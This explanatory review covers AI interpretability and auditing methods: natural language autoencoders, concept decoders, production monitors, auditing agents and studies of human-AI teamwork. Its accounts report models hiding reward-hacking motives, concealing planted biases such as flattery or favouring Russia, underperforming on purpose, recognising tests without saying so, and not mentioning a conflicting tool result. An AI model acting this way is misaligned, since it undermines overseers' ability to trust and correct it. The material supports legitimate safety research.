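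The style of the descriptions also comes from the verbalizer's initial training. Because the verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Some of the summaries' style remains after the rest of its training. When a description contains a phrase such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", the wording comes from the verbalizer and isn't a record of words that passed through the target model.

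### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and long before the model replied. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English next to replies left in the original language. They later found such examples, which are good evidence for the hypothesis because they came from the training data and not from further descriptions.

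In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the separate method didn't test it.

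Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that a model had recognized a test without saying so. These signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief and tracked how often signs of it appeared. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed level in every evaluation. As expected, the signs became more frequent when they strengthened an internal pattern associated with being tested, and less frequent when they weakened it.

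The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The researchers counted a run if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per description would produce a false positive in about 5% of runs. The method can also miss real cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's own text mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the 50 tokens covered so little of a long response.

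The researchers tested whether the descriptions help an auditor by using a model whose odd behavior had a cause they already knew. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented research about 52 biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. AI agents then had to discover the cause of its behavior. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

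That is a clear improvement, though at least 85% of the audits still failed. The descriptions helped agents connect a habit to its cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is sensible but favours this kind of tool.

It is also unclear where the successful descriptions came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned the invented research too. When a description named that research, the verbalizer may have been drawing on what it had already learned rather than on the activation. An auditor would still learn something about the model's training, but less about what the model was doing at that moment. The auditors were also AI agents, so the game doesn't show how well people judge such descriptions.

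### Errors that sound right

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. One description of a poem quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the poem. A user can catch this kind of error by reading the poem, but has nothing similar to check a claim about the model's reasoning against.

The broad themes of the descriptions are more reliable than the details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors may persist through training because they help the reconstructor, as even the wrong Korean chronicle still points to Korean history. Consistent with this, deleting true claims from descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those on a related subject did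 more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean that more of the claims are true.

People are likely to overlook these errors. A false sentence is usually about the right subject, which makes it plausible, and people tend to stop looking once they have a plausible explanation. Reading the sentence also takes no training, so a user won't feel the confusion that made a few data scientists suspicious of SHAP's charts.

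Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration, lets anyone pick tokens from a conversation and read their descriptions. It includes a warning that the descriptions can be incorrect. The data scientists in the 2020 study had a tutorial and still misread the charts, so a warning is unlikely to be enough, and users also need a way to test the descriptions.

### Changing the activation to test a sentence

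Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several checks, which differ in effort and in what they can show.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sentence with the original text | Whether the verbalizer invented a detail | It doesn't cover claims about reasoning |
| Read the descriptions of neighbouring tokens | Whether the claim recurs, as true claims do more often | An error can recur too |
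| Delete the sentence and reconstruct the activation again | Whether the sentence carried information | Results for single sentences are noisy |
| Edit the sentence and change the activation to match | Whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted | The change often fails or garbles the output |
| Use a different interpretability method | Whether separate evidence agrees | It takes more time and expertise |

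The fourth check resembles counterfactual testing, in which an auditor changes one word of an input. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them, Δ, to alter the original activation:

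*h*(new) = *h* + *α* · ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. When *α* was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers estimated that this worked only about half the time. One odd result was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the edit can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the original sentence was true, because a strong push towards "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit". Making the same change while the model writes a poem with a different rhyme could test this. If "mouse" appeared there just as often, the original result would be little evidence that the model had planned "rabbit".

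Another experiment partly addresses this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. The edit can't have worked simply by promoting a word, since it didn't add the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear when the researchers sent the same request through Anthropic's public interface.

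A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the sentence may be false or the tool may be applied to the wrong layer. Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but the same procedure worked consistently in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

A second method can help settle such cases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers with one linear calculation per layer. A calculation this simple is probably less able to introduce made-up details than a language model is. They present the work as preliminary.

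Users cannot test every sentence the verbalizer writes. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. Users therefore have to choose a few tokens or ask another model to search the descriptions, in which case they also have to check that model's summary.

### Answers built from a list of concepts

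Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders limit the information the translator receives. An encoder converts activations into a short list of active concepts, drawn from a large learned set. A decoder reads this list and a user's question, then writes an answer. Training rewards the pair for predicting the target model's behaviour, so the list has to contain information about what the model will do. In Anthropic's method, the text instead has to contain whatever helps recreate the activations. Transluce has used its decoders to detect attempts to get around a model's safety training and cases where a model relied on a secret hint.

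This design only partly grounds the answers in the model's mechanisms, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that it forces them to be grounded. The decoder can't use an activation that the list leaves out, but it can still misread the list or fill gaps with a guess. The label on each concept is also an interpretation, usually based on the texts that activate it. The main advantage for the person using the tool is that the list is short enough to inspect. If the decoder answers that the model represents its user as Russian, and nothing on the list concerns Russia, language or nationality, the person reading the list has a reason to doubt the answer.

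However, a decoder asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible answer based on the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained related question-answering models, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. A verbalizer that writes a description without being asked a question has no such hint, so an unprompted reference to Russian is better evidence. But users then depend on the verbalizer to mention what they need to know.

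### Use in monitors

Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). Lindsey writes that this translation is proving tractable, but the interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team once aimed mainly for a complete account of how models work, which has proved difficult. It now gives priority to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

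Studying what happens inside a model is urgent partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less auditors can learn from a transcript about why it acted.

The team's caution fits the evidence from the audits. When a monitor flags a run, people can read the transcript and test the suspicion by other means, so a false sentence mostly wastes their time. Missed problems are a greater concern because nobody looks further when a monitor flags nothing. In the blackmail test, the descriptions left out suspicions that the model had written down.

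## Whether people and AI do better together

Most of the tools described so far rest on the assumption that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that any well-designed form of AI assistance should allow this. In experiments on many other kinds of work, the average result goes against the assumption. AI agents can also now carry out whole audits on their own, so designers need a reason to include a person.

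### A stricter test than helping the person

Complementarity is the case in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the errors that each makes on the same cases:

*L*(team) < min[*L*(person), *L*(AI)]

Here *L* is a measure of error, such as the share of wrong answers. The team has to beat the person or the AI working alone, whichever is better. Beating only the person is easier, because someone who copies every answer from a more accurate AI will improve on their own score without contributing anything.

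Here is an example with invented numbers. A person and an AI each judge whether an agent cheated in 100 transcripts:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 50 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 30 | 10 |

On 100 transcripts, the AI alone is 80% accurate and the person alone is 60% accurate. The person then sees the AI's answers. They disagree on 40 transcripts, where the AI is right on 30 and the person on 10. The person can't tell who is right and sides with the AI on half of each group, which gives 15 right answers from the first and 5 from the second. With the 50 transcripts on which both were right, the team scores 70%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

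Let *k* be how often the person overrules the AI when the AI is wrong and the person is right, and *m* how often they overrule it when the AI is right and the person is wrong. The team's score is then 80 + 10*k* − 30*m* percent, which beats the AI only if *k* is more than three times *m*. This person therefore needs to be good at recognizing the AI's mistakes, despite being worse than the AI at the task. With perfect judgment about whom to believe (*k* = 1, *m* = 0), the team would score 90%.

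### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives average differences as Hedges' *g*, in units of the typical spread of the data.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
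|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. The average gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

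In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at knowing when to trust it. They cite an experiment in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong described an AI's weak areas to online workers. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

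Using the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores as the baseline slightly inflates it, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. Some of the studies estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, so their scores were noisy. This bias could explain part of a small average loss from combining people and AI, but probably not the large loss where the AI was stronger than the person.

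These experiments mostly used older AI that classified or predicted things. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for papers, judge which to include and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). By the paper's counts, 451 experiments allowed the comparison with people alone, but only 54 allowed the stricter comparison with the better of the two.

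The agents may have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. A second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong statistics in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably under-represented. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies showed the same pattern.

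Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few for a conclusion. The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone, but this was one of many comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

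### Combining judgments about AI

Two studies tested whether people and AI do better together at overseeing AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI model check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's model Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

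The researchers then gave people help with the 280 sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This meets the stricter test, but the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. As people became more practised, the help stopped working, and showing the AI's verdict became harmful.

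A larger study a year later had less success. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They had deliberately picked tasks that AI finds hard. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. The study measures what each could add to the other:

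- The *opportunity* is the share of items on which the people are right and the AI is wrong, here 12.7%.
- The *risk* is the share on which the AI is right and the people are wrong, here 15.5%.

Someone who always knew which answer to believe would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A method for choosing between the answers would need to pick the people's answer only about 1.2 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong to beat Sonnet. Yet in tests of 260 set-ups, even the best-scoring method for each set-up did slightly worse on average than always using the better party's answer. The AI's confidence was a poor guide. A right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in about 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

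Assistance made people's errors more like the AI's. In one version, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Their accuracy rose where Sonnet was right, so the loss hardly showed in their total score. They also recognized only 81.2% of unsafe plans, compared with 89.7% without help. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so some of the difference may have other causes, but a second form of assistance, with Gemini, had a similar pattern.

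In the fact-checking study, showing people evidence without a verdict worked. Shi and colleagues didn't try this. An auditing tool could likewise show the relevant outputs before it shows the assistant model's conclusion.

### Agents that audit on their own

Unlike the assistant model in AdaTest++, an auditing agent decides what to test and what to conclude. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an agent could find planted flaws. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, then trained them not to admit it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It questioned each target, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses.

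One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the target. When it used a tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another. A human investigator goes through the same stages, from a surprising output to a hypothesis and then a controlled comparison.

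Overall, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue. The target's training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest.

The agent's mistakes also resembled people's. When it could read summaries of an earlier automated audit, it questioned the target less, at about a third of the usual rate, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries. It missed behaviours it usually found without them. In another case, the planted behaviour was that the model grew increasingly excitable during a conversation. The summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

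Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier contests in which human teams looked for planted behaviours. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, people who could only chat with the models couldn't pick out those that were underperforming on purpose. The targets and tools were different, so we can't tell from these results whether the agent is better or worse than people, or whether a mixed team would beat both. Such comparisons are hard to run because people can't repeat a contest once they know the answer, whereas an agent can start afresh each time.

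The success rates may also overstate how useful the agent would be in practice. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, even if the other nine were wrong. The agent also knew there was something to find and didn't have to decide whether it mattered.

### Judging what is worth investigating

AI is now very good at answering a research question that someone else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and had them design one experiment after another, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better overall than the best human expert for each problem, and was equivalent to an expert with 2.3 times the computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about a thirtieth as much.

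Models have done worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test uses 92 pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

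With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. A more serious limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement also estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the model had little chance to think or search the web.

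In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) fits this pattern less well. It compared AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish, and found that the AI matched the papers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Good ideas that nobody pursued do not count under this measure.

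These results suggest that in auditing, an agent should do most of the testing, while people decide what to look for and what counts as a failure. The more successful teams also divided the work. This judgment applies to late 2026, though, and the evidence that people choose better questions is much weaker than the evidence that AI can run the tests.

### Collaborative causal sensemaking

A different answer is to train AI to be a better partner. Jain (2025) argues in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that human-AI teams disappoint because developers train models to produce answers on their own. Jain proposes training models to work with people to build, critique and revise a shared understanding of what causes what and what they are trying to achieve.

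The main example is an assistant that helps a physics teacher. When a student misapplies Newton's third law, the assistant notices that the student's diagrams are right and only the explanations are wrong, and suggests to the teacher that the problem may be the vocabulary. An ordinary assistant would prescribe a worksheet. The teacher and the assistant test the idea, the teacher changes the plan, and the assistant remembers what they learned. In an audit, if the auditor suspects that negation causes the failures, an assistant model could likewise point out that several failing sentences contain no negation, and propose a test to distinguish negation from another explanation.

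Jain sketches what training might reward:

*J* ≈ task reward − *λ*₁ · *d*(beliefs) − *λ*₂ · *d*(goals)

Each *d* is the distance between the person's and the AI's view, and each *λ* sets how much that distance matters. As written, the formula rewards an AI for adopting the person's mistakes or persuading the person to adopt its own. Jain recognizes both dangers and says the AI should keep its own hypotheses and challenge the person when the evidence is against them. But the formula doesn't include that requirement, and the proposal leaves the question of when an AI should disagree as one of five open research problems.

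Jain's proposal is also in tension with the results of Shi and colleagues, who found that people could improve on the AI only because they made different mistakes, and that assistance made their mistakes more alike. A closer shared view could have the same effect. The proposal would therefore need to help people and AI agree on goals and settled facts while leaving them free to differ about the open question. Jain reports no experiments, so nobody knows whether training can achieve this.

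### What a sound trial would measure

A trial of an auditing tool needs at least three conditions: a person with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and a person with the new tool. A fourth, with a feature removed, would show whether that feature helps, which the study of AdaTest++ couldn't do without a control group. The target models should include some with planted flaws, so that researchers know what there is to find, and some without. Here are invented results for 40 planted flaws of ten types:

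| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| False findings | 6 | 30 | 8 |
| Share of findings that are true | 73% | 44% | 73% |
| Types of flaw found | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Hours of a person's time | 80 | 2 | 50 |

The team finds more flaws than the person and two fewer than the AI, but it also reports 22 fewer false findings than the AI. The team therefore does better than the AI overall if a false finding does more than one-eleventh as much harm as a missed flaw. The team also finds the most types of flaw, which matters when missing a whole type is worse than missing one more example. Researchers should decide how to weigh these measures before the trial, because afterward they could choose one that favors their tool.

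A fair trial would also give the AI alone the same budget as the auditor and AI together, since a company that pays for 50 hours of an auditor's time could spend that money on many more runs of the AI.

Auditors should also state how likely each finding is to be true. The Brier score measures how good these estimates are:

Brier score = (1/*n*) · Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of finding *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the finding is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A false finding stated at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, and one stated at 60% adds 0.36. If researchers only counted findings, they would miss when a tool makes people more confident in their mistakes, as the redesigned Magentic-UI interface seemed to. For the same reason, they should separately report how often people correct the AI when it is wrong and how often they accept it when it is right.

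Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. They also warn that the original model has quirks of its own, so a finding that looks false may be real. Researchers can test doubtful findings on new inputs and have people check the results, since AI judges miss many problems. They should also repeat the trial after several weeks of use, because help that works for beginners may not work for practised auditors.

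Such a trial would need nearly 400 independent audits in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of audits that find the flaw. It would need fewer people if each person audited several models under different conditions. Most studies of auditing tools have had between 6 and 70 participants, which is enough to learn how people use a tool but rarely enough to show that people using it do better than the AI alone.
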